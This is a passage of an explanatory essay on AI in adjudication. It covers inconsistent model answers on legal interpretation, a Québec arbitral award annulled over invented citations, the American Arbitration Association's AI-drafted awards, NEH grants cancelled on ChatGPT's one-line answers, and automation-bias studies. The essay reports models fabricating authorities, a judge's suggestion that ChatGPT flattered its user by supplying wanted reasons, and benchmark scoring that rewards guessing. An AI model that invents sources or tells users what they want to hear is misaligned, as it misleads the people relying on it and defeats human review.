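A losing party can usually appeal a trial court's ruling, so a model in the trial judge's place would not always make the final decision. Its ruling would be final for a losing party who can't afford an appeal or misses the deadline.

### How small changes alter legal answers

*Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 article by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that models are not ready to interpret legal texts for judges. It describes a reliability gap, where answers change with details that shouldn't matter. It also describes an epistemic gap, where even a stable answer may measure the wrong thing, just as a perfectly run opinion poll would be a poor way to find the temperature of the sun.

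They reran examples that supporters of the practice had published, to show the reliability gap. One was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. An early OpenAI model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.

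The later model's preference also changed with its own phrasing. When its answer began "the … filing", it was twice as likely to continue with "first" as with "second". When the answer began "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. When the two filings were presented as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet picked A more than 90% of the time, whichever filing was labeled A. The order affected GPT-4 less, but the spouses' names also affected its answers. It immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when Jennie filed and Mark paid, and 49% when the names were swapped.

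Another example came from a real insurance case, in which Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" and got a yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and got a no. The answer depended partly on the definition of landscaping the model had just generated. If the definition's list of examples ended with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of yes to no answers rose by 71%.

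All of these models are now old. Newer ones seem steadier on at least some questions. When Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to tell it that it was in an experiment, it again scored 100%. But that was one rewording of a problem with extensive legal materials, and wording can matter more when a clause is ambiguous. GPT-5 was also one of the models whose advice changed between Zhang and colleagues' gain and loss wordings.

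Newer models can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer arrives and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The choice between these models in effect determined the advice, and running either one again would almost always have produced the same answer.

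The epistemic gap is harder to test, because it requires correct answers from an independent source. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) used people's answers to similar questions about legal wording, and found at best a moderate correlation with the models' answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used real contracts instead. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%.

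This answers part of the criticism, since the parties really had agreed to the hidden term. The models were nearly perfect when the term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, which still beat every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. Choosing the most plausible term therefore often gives the right answer in contract cases, but it is least reliable for a party who bargained for something unusual. A court filling a real gap faces the further problem that the parties may never have agreed on a term.

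### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

If future models matched GPT-5's score across everything a court does, they might meet the standard for deciding cases that the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed in 2019. Under his proposal, evaluators would compare opinions by software and by human judges without knowing which was which. In his view, if the software's opinions were as persuasive, it wouldn't matter how the software had produced them, since nobody can directly observe how a human judge reasons either.

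Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a persuasive opinion used to be evidence that someone had done the legal work, and that this is no longer true when a model can write one. GPT-4o's realist opinion in the war-crimes case is a good example, since it gave new reasons for a result that never changed. But the human judges in that experiment weren't candid either. The defendant's character influenced their decisions and none of them mentioned it, so insincere reasons can't disqualify only the models. Persuasiveness seems a poor test for both, because a well-written opinion can get a fact wrong, such as the date of a house move, and few readers will check.

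Aziz Huq, another law professor, asked in 2020 whether people have a right to a human decision. He considered several grounds for one, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none supports a general right. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. That standard works well for predictions. New York law told judges to decide bail only on the risk that a defendant would flee, and Posner and Saran cite a study in which a predictive model could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Someone can check such a model's probabilities against whether released defendants return to court. But no later event shows whether "Nebraska law applies" is correct, and many other legal questions also have no outcome against which to calibrate a model.

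Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, made a broader objection in 1976. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgment, and argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. On this view, GPT-5's score is irrelevant. The argument helps explain why someone facing prison might object to a machine's sentence even if it was the right length. It is much less convincing for Wyoming's rule, because finding out where a car crashed takes no wisdom, and a passenger who loses $500,000 to a judge's mistake gains nothing from the judge's experience of life. But somebody has to sort the cases that need judgment from those that don't, and the sorting may need judgment too.

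A narrower claim is that whoever makes a decision must be able to answer for it. For a judge, this means giving reasons, facing criticism and accepting reversal by a higher court. It can't mean paying for mistakes, because US judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings. A higher court could reverse a model's ruling too, but the requirement to give reasons is harder for a model to meet. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives are what drove its decision. For a case that could go either way, he added, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

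Posner's remark concerns only responsibility, because accuracy is not at stake in a coin flip. It applies most strongly to close cases whose consequences no appeal can undo, such as years already spent in prison, and only weakly to a small debt governed by a clear rule. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might resolve such low-stakes disputes, subject to review by human judges. The parties would need to be able to afford that review.

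### Judges who already consult models

Surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Newsom disclosed his trampoline question in a concurring opinion, which a judge writes to add separate reasoning while agreeing with the result. The model's answer didn't determine the outcome. In a second concurrence in 2024, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times and discussed how the answers varied. Disclosing these questions lets other people repeat the tests, as Grimmelmann and colleagues did with the trampoline.

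*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger role for a model, which helps write the opinion while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. Although the model's role is still formally advisory, if the draft already contains a result, the judge has to find any mistake in well-written text while facing a full caseload. A judge who wrote down a provisional ruling before reading the draft would at least have something to compare it with.

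Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that either side can contest. They also propose contract clauses in which the parties agree in advance on a model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disagreed so much about breaking contracts that a well-advised party could use such a clause to pick a favourable answer before any dispute arose. Treating predictions as evidence is safer because the opposing lawyer can ask the same question with the options reversed, or ask another company's model, and show the judge what changed.

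## An arbitral award annulled in Québec, and an arbitration service that drafts with AI

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. The parties to a contract agree that a person they choose, the arbitrator, will settle any dispute between them. The arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding decision called an award. Companies often prefer arbitration because it can be faster than court and they can pick someone who knows their industry, but they give up most of their right to appeal. If the car-accident case that researchers gave to federal judges had been real, a higher court could have corrected the judges who applied the wrong state's law, whereas usually nobody can correct an arbitrator who makes the same mistake.

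Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set out Quebec's version of these rules on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360. The losing party has three months to ask a court to annul an award, and can do so only on a few grounds, such as a departure from the agreed procedure or a conflict with public policy. The court can't review whether the award is correct, so a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands. An award is therefore about as close to a final decision as a civil dispute gets. Sheehan annulled the award in this case because it relied on legal authorities that didn't exist.

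### A claim dismissed on invented authorities

Centre de Santé Osman runs a care home in Montreal. In August 2019, it agreed to provide places for a public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The first resident arrived in July 2022, and Osman claimed about C$1.2 million for the time it had kept beds available. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the agreement, Osman then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but its trade association, ARIHQ, didn't send one until August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

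The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the deadline was invalid, since Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later, without deciding whether the authority owed the money.

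In his reasoning, Jeanniot cited five authorities: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration. Nobody could find the article. The court decisions had reference numbers in the correct format, but each number belonged to an unrelated case. Québec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration didn't exist either. The award cited other cases only where it summarised the parties' arguments, so Jeanniot's own reasoning cited no real authority.

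Lawyers have been submitting invented cases to courts for several years. English courts alone have dealt with about 50 such incidents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's review of the ruling, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. An invented case in a lawyer's brief is only advice, which the opposing lawyer or the judge can check and reject, but one in an award is already part of the decision.

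### The rule against delegating a decision

Osman and ARIHQ argued that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision-making power to a generative AI tool. Québec's list of grounds for annulment doesn't mention AI, so they had to show that he had departed from the agreed procedure. Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, which prevents outsiders from influencing the result. Writing the reasons is part of deciding. Sheehan quoted an appeal court's observation that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

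The rule still lets arbitrators use clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as the arbitrators remain responsible for the reasons. The health authority cited cases in which courts had upheld immigration decisions made with the help of software called Chinook. Sheehan replied that the evidence in those cases showed an officer had made each decision. Chinook displayed the files in a more convenient form and used no AI to decide them.

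No expert testified that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan inferred it from the invented authorities, and found it more likely than not that Jeanniot's authority "was delegated" and that he had given up his role of reviewing the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He also said that not every use of AI or wrong reference would void an award. In his view, courts should consider how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result, so an award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor issue.

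Jeanniot has given a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told the publication Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, based on his own assessment, and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, a person made the decision and the AI only added citations. The invented authorities prove that nobody checked the text before he signed it, but not who chose the result. Sheehan's finding that Jeanniot failed to review the award is therefore better supported than his finding of delegation. Even on Jeanniot's account, the tool did some damage, because an arbitrator who looks for authorities may find that the law is against him, and a tool that invents support for any conclusion removes that check.

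The result may have been right. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the award violated public policy, partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar clause, which gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. That decision supported a better argument than the cases the tool invented, which supported the theory that a contract can make someone forfeit the right to sue. Sheehan thought only legislation could do that.

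This makes it harder to accept Sheehan's conclusion that the breach probably had a significant effect on the outcome. An arbitrator who checked the citations might have found the real case and dismissed the claim anyway. In England, the losing party would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, concludes that there was a direct link between the invented authorities and the result. It also reports that most courts applying the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, require either a serious defect or a connection between the defect and the award. A similar award could survive in a court that gives more weight to the outcome.

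### Why models invent sources

A legal citation is easy to imitate because most of it follows a pattern. The award cited, for example, "2005 QCCA 591", which is a year, an abbreviation for the Court of Appeal and a number. A model can learn this format from thousands of examples, but the format doesn't show which number belongs to which case.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically that pre-training pushes models towards such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They begin with an imaginary quiz. Half of its statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random but plausible falsehoods. The model marks a statement as true if it gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. A model that can't separate the two groups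 must be giving falsehoods a substantial share of its probability, so it will sometimes generate them. The result is

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid answers and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the text. Pre-training tends to make it small. If the model gets 10% of the quiz wrong, it should therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time. If someone's birthday wasn't in its training data, the model does no better than chance on the quiz, and almost any date it gives will be wrong.

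The researchers used an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model is missing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

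This argument explains why models invent birthdays better than it explains why they invent citations. In an updated version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that most publications are mentioned many times, so models should rarely invent them. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. A minor Quebec ruling may be mentioned so rarely that the birthday argument applies too, but nobody has tested that.

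Hallucination also isn't mathematically inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never invents anything. Such a model would be useless, but it shows that a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer when unsure, and later training can teach models to do this.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage them from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini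 made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

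p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. This is the same kind of threshold as in the triage example, with answering as the action.

| Confidence required (t) | Cost of an error | Expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

At the 90% threshold, a model with 80% confidence in a citation should leave it out. Whoever writes the test still has to choose the threshold t. A penalty that suits a trivia game would be far too low for an arbitrator's award, where one invented case can cause the parties months of delay.

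The 2026 version includes an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered 4,326 factual questions under different stated penalties for errors. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model still scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

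The researchers also tested a simple precaution: the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, because it sometimes discarded a correct answer. When the scoring deducted a point for each error and the question included this rule, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to adopt the precaution only under the second scoring system.

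In the experiment where an "I abstain" option made small open models decline far more often, Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold for answering, but the threshold still barely affected their choices. Without the "I abstain" line, one model made inconsistent choices on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one.

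A court citation doesn't need any of this, because anyone can look it up in a few minutes. A program could check that each reference number matches the case name beside it, and would have flagged all three court decisions in Jeanniot's award.

### An accusation without invented cases

It is much harder to prove that an arbitrator delegated a decision to AI when the cited cases are real. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a US court to annul the award, claiming that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), a post on a US law blog, reproduces the main arguments. The award contained statements that nobody had made in the arbitration, including that the children's game platform Roblox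 was succeeding with horror elements. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, a summary from an arbitration centre in Silicon Valley, lists further allegations that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and had said he wanted to finish before a trip. He issued the award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays.

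None of this shows who decided the case. ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence, and 15 days is enough time for a person to write an award. The facts from outside the record are better evidence that something went wrong, but people also add things they half remember. Relying on facts that neither side had a chance to answer may be unfair whether the arbitrator got them from a model or from memory.

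Valve replied that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for submitting invented cases. It also pointed out that the request to annul the award attributed a quotation to an 1853 ruling that doesn't contain it. In December 2025, the judge dismissed the request because the amount in dispute didn't exceed $75,000, as it must for a federal court to hear this type of case. She didn't decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether doing so would have voided the award.

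### A service that drafts awards openly

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. Both parties must consent to using it. The system summarises their claims and evidence, and the parties check the summary. The system then drafts an award with reasons, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and signs it.

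In the Québec case, Osman and ARIHQ could complain that Jeanniot had departed from the procedure they had agreed to. Parties who choose an AI draft have agreed to its use, so much of that objection does not apply to them. A builder who accepts the service after a dispute begins, when he knows what is at stake, has given better consent than one who signed a standard contract years earlier. Consent may not be enough in France, where the law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. According to Mayer Brown, a French court could annul an award that a person signed but an AI decided.

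The parties' check of the summary is probably the most useful safeguard against factual errors. Each side knows the project and has a financial reason to notice a missing invoice or a wrong date, and can correct it before the system drafts anything. The check protects them less against errors in reasoning, such as giving a document too little weight or misreading a clause. Limiting the service to documents also avoids asking a model to judge whether a witness is lying.

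The human arbitrator is the only safeguard against bad reasoning in the AI's draft, but there appears to be no published figure for how often arbitrators change these drafts.

### What the signature adds

Suppose 2 in every 100 drafts reach the wrong result. An arbitrator who corrects one of them and leaves the other 98 alone cuts the number of errors in half. If she also overturns one correct draft, she is back to two errors, and the parties have paid for a review that achieved nothing. In general, a review reduces errors only if

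e × c > (1 − e) × s,

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of correct drafts that she spoils. With e at 2% and c at 50%, the reviewer has to spoil fewer than about 1% of the correct drafts. With e at 10%, she could spoil up to about 5.5% and still help. As the drafts improve, the reviewer has to be more careful about overruling them.

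Publishing how often arbitrators change the drafts would help, but it wouldn't show whether they review them properly. If they leave 98% unchanged, they may be reading excellent drafts carefully or signing them unread. The association could find out by giving arbitrators test drafts with planted errors and counting how many of the errors they correct. This would add to the cost of a service meant to make small disputes cheaper to resolve, but a few dozen test drafts would be enough to identify an arbitrator who corrects almost nothing.

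A signature also identifies a person who has accepted responsibility for the reasons, and in countries such as France the award may be invalid without one. But if the arbitrator signs the draft without reading it, the signature may not make the award any more accurate, and the losing party will struggle to reverse the model's decision.

The losing party may also be unable to prove that this happened. Jeanniot's award cited authorities that anyone could check and find did not exist. With a better tool that cited real ones, he could have delegated just as much without leaving a trace. Osman could have run the same documents through a model and compared its output with the award, but a match would prove little, since a good arbitrator and a good model should often agree. Notes that the arbitrator made before opening the draft, earlier versions of the award and a record of how long the draft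 was open would be better evidence, but the parties will often be unable to see these because deliberations are secret.

Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to record how they use AI, partly for their own protection. An arbitrator who decided a case independently can use the record to show that, but one who didn't has little reason to keep an honest record. The American Arbitration Association is better able to check whether arbitrators decided independently, because its own system produces the drafts and it can compare them with the awards that arbitrators sign.

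## US humanities grants cancelled on ChatGPT's answers

The US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025. The recipients sued, and the court made the government hand over emails and spreadsheets and let the recipients' lawyers question officials under oath. This produced much better evidence of who made the decisions than the losing party in an arbitration can usually get. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful.

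The grants, worth over $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and documentaries. Before the agency awards a grant, outside experts and staff assess the application, a council of mostly private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chairperson decides. The agency had rarely cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, an official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

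### How two officials built the list

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. This first review did not end any grants.

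On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, a cost-cutting body that Trump had created within his executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". Fox and Cavanaugh received the staff's ratings the next day and used them as a starting point.

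Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each project's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, add an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications or the experts' reviews of them. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists as "DEI rationales" and combined them with the staff's ratings.

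### A question that invites "yes"

Some of ChatGPT's answers are hard to connect with any usual meaning of DEI:

| Project | Answer | Explanation, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | shares valuable cultural heritage |
| An edition of surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | Yes | adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | celebrates Dutch colonial culture |
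| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | recognises Chinese American veterans |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | focuses on veterans |

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. She cited no test of this idea. The wording of the question could explain many of the answers by itself, since almost any project about people or their past relates to diversity "at all".

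The required format also put the answer before the explanation. Unless the model reasoned before replying, its explanation only had to fit the "Yes" it had already given. Someone reading the list would have seen an apparent reason for each classification, but that reason may have played no part in producing it.

A wrong "yes" could do much more harm than a wrong "no", because it could end someone's funding halfway through a book, while a wrong "no" would leave a grant running that experts had already approved. Asking for a "yes" at the slightest connection in effect set the threshold for cancelling a grant close to zero, even though a cancellation is hard to undo.

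A better prompt would have solved only part of the problem. With a definition of DEI and the full application, ChatGPT would probably have cleared the Boston Pops. But it also flagged a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox defended that label under oath on the grounds that the film concerned "marginalized female voices", so a model that applied his criterion perfectly would still have flagged it.

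### The acting chairman's signature

DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE ended because of a DEI label, and found that it cancelled the other roughly 400 because the previous administration had awarded them. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection, while a "yes" was enough to end it, since Cavanaugh agreed that no DEI-related grant could be on the list to keep.

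This makes it hard to tell how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. The final lists also combined its answers with the staff's ratings, so not all of the 1,057 cancellations can be attributed to the model. For many recipients, ChatGPT may have supplied only a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway, much as the arbitrator in Québec said he had used AI to support a result he had already reached.

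Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling funding where the rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the cancellation letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed as the signature. Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 letters to organisations had gone out in one night.

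McDonald later testified that he "was the final decider". But he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and he hadn't known that anyone had used ChatGPT. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

Meaningful human involvement requires information, time, competence and authority, and nobody in this process had all four. McDonald had the competence, and when lawyers showed him individual grants, he quickly identified several labels that made no sense. But he lacked the authority to act on what he saw, and DOGE was pressing him to finish within days. Fox and Cavanaugh had the authority in practice, though not in law, but they knew little about the humanities and had read only short descriptions of the grants. Where ChatGPT's "yes" was the only mark against a grant, its answer was close to a final decision, even though three people were involved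 before the letter went out. The European Union's highest court has drawn a similar conclusion about credit scores on which lenders rely heavily.

The recipients couldn't have learned any of this from their letters. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. When the case began, the government gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned generative AI. The use of ChatGPT emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Most people who lose a benefit can't afford a lawsuit on that scale, so a right to challenge the decision would be much more useful if the letter had to disclose how the agency made it.

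### What made the cancellations unlawful

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, and ChatGPT's unreliability was not one of them.

The first ground was that DOGE lacked authority over the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to the agency's chairperson, not to DOGE, and the president can't transfer that power by executive order. This ground would have been just as strong if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves.

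The second was freedom of speech. These grants supported what private scholars and artists wanted to say, so officials could not withdraw them to punish a viewpoint or an association with a political opponent. A government may still promote its own message, and Congress may decline to fund a kind of activity. The constitutional violation lies in the motive, so it didn't matter whether the DEI label was correct. The government cancelled the Boston Pops project because it wrongly thought the project had to do with DEI.

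The third was equal protection, the rule against treating people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. Fox's keyword list already sorted projects by such characteristics, and ChatGPT's explanations did the same in hundreds more cases. For example, ChatGPT labelled a documentary about a massacre as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. When asked why that made the documentary DEI, Fox replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

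The recipients had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the law governing agency decisions. Of their claims, this was the closest to a test of whether an agency may rely on a chatbot's one-line answers. McMahon didn't decide it, because the recipients had won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had put her power to hear it in doubt. An agency with proper authority and a lawful criterion could use an equally crude prompt without violating this ruling, although it might well lose on the argument she left open.

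### Whose classifications they were

The government argued that if anything had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the argument to lawyers blaming ChatGPT for the invented cases in their briefs. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox pasted the answers into his lists word for word, and the government could not name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

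This seems clearly right. If officials could avoid responsibility by having a model sort the grants, constitutional limits would apply only to agencies that sorted them themselves. OpenAI was also badly placed to prevent the harm, since it had no way of knowing that officials would cancel a grant because of a "yes".

An agency might instead give a model a lawful criterion, such as poor financial reporting, and the model might still mark down projects about minorities. McMahon's reasoning appears to cover this, because she held that classifications belong to the government once it adopts them in its official actions. She also noted that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race. But such a case would be much harder to prove. ChatGPT's explanations explicitly mentioned that a project was about Black or Jewish people. If Fox had asked only for "yes" or "no", the recipients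 would have had to establish the pattern statistically.

Responsibility in this sense did not lead to compensation. The recipients had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official roles, and McMahon awarded no damages.

### What the court could restore

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and treat them as having no legal effect. She also barred it from using the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, described this as the reinstatement of every grant. The order restored the grants' legal status, but McMahon specified that it did not require immediate payment. Claims for money owed under a federal contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

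The grant money was still available because McMahon had set the cancellations aside in an earlier order in 2025 and told the agency to hold the funds while the case continued. The Authors Guild compared this arrangement to escrow and said the agency refused to release more in the meantime. McMahon had also dismissed claims about the closure of the agency's programmes and cuts to its staff, so the ruling in May covered only the cancelled grants.

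No order could preserve the recipients' time in the same way. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing about a temple theft, had a $60,000 grant that required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant period was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship that depended on the agency's money, and Nicole Jenkins had passed up other funding to accept her grant. The cancellations were legally reversible, but a year later the court could not restore the recipients' earlier circumstances.

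A short delay before the letters took effect would have prevented much of this. If recipients had been given ChatGPT's explanation and 30 days to reply, the Boston Symphony could have pointed out the mistake in one paragraph. The letters cited "exceptional circumstances" for skipping the usual notice. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to stop government employees from "dragging their feet".

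### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

McDonald noticed bad labels but had no power to remove them. Reviewers with that power may still miss errors because of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either correct advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors were free to use other resources and ignore the advice. Those given the flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 21. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone is unlikely to be enough of a safeguard.

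That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference could come from the good advice helping. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) included a group without AI. About half of its 758 management consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Access to a persuasive wrong answer made many skilled people do worse on a problem they could have solved themselves.

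Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though the researchers had written its prompt carefully and given it the whole case, which a busy doctor might not do. Still, most of GPT-4's advantage disappeared when doctors were in charge of the diagnosis.

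*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and was concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used older systems that were not language models.

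These results make it hard to defend human review as a general way to improve accuracy. They are less decisive for irreversible actions, because an average counts every error equally. A reviewer who spoils several good decisions could still be worthwhile if she stops one disastrous one. The trials don't show how often reviewers stop disastrous decisions. Errors would also be rarer in real use than three in six, which would probably make reviewers less alert.

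### Green's case against oversight rules

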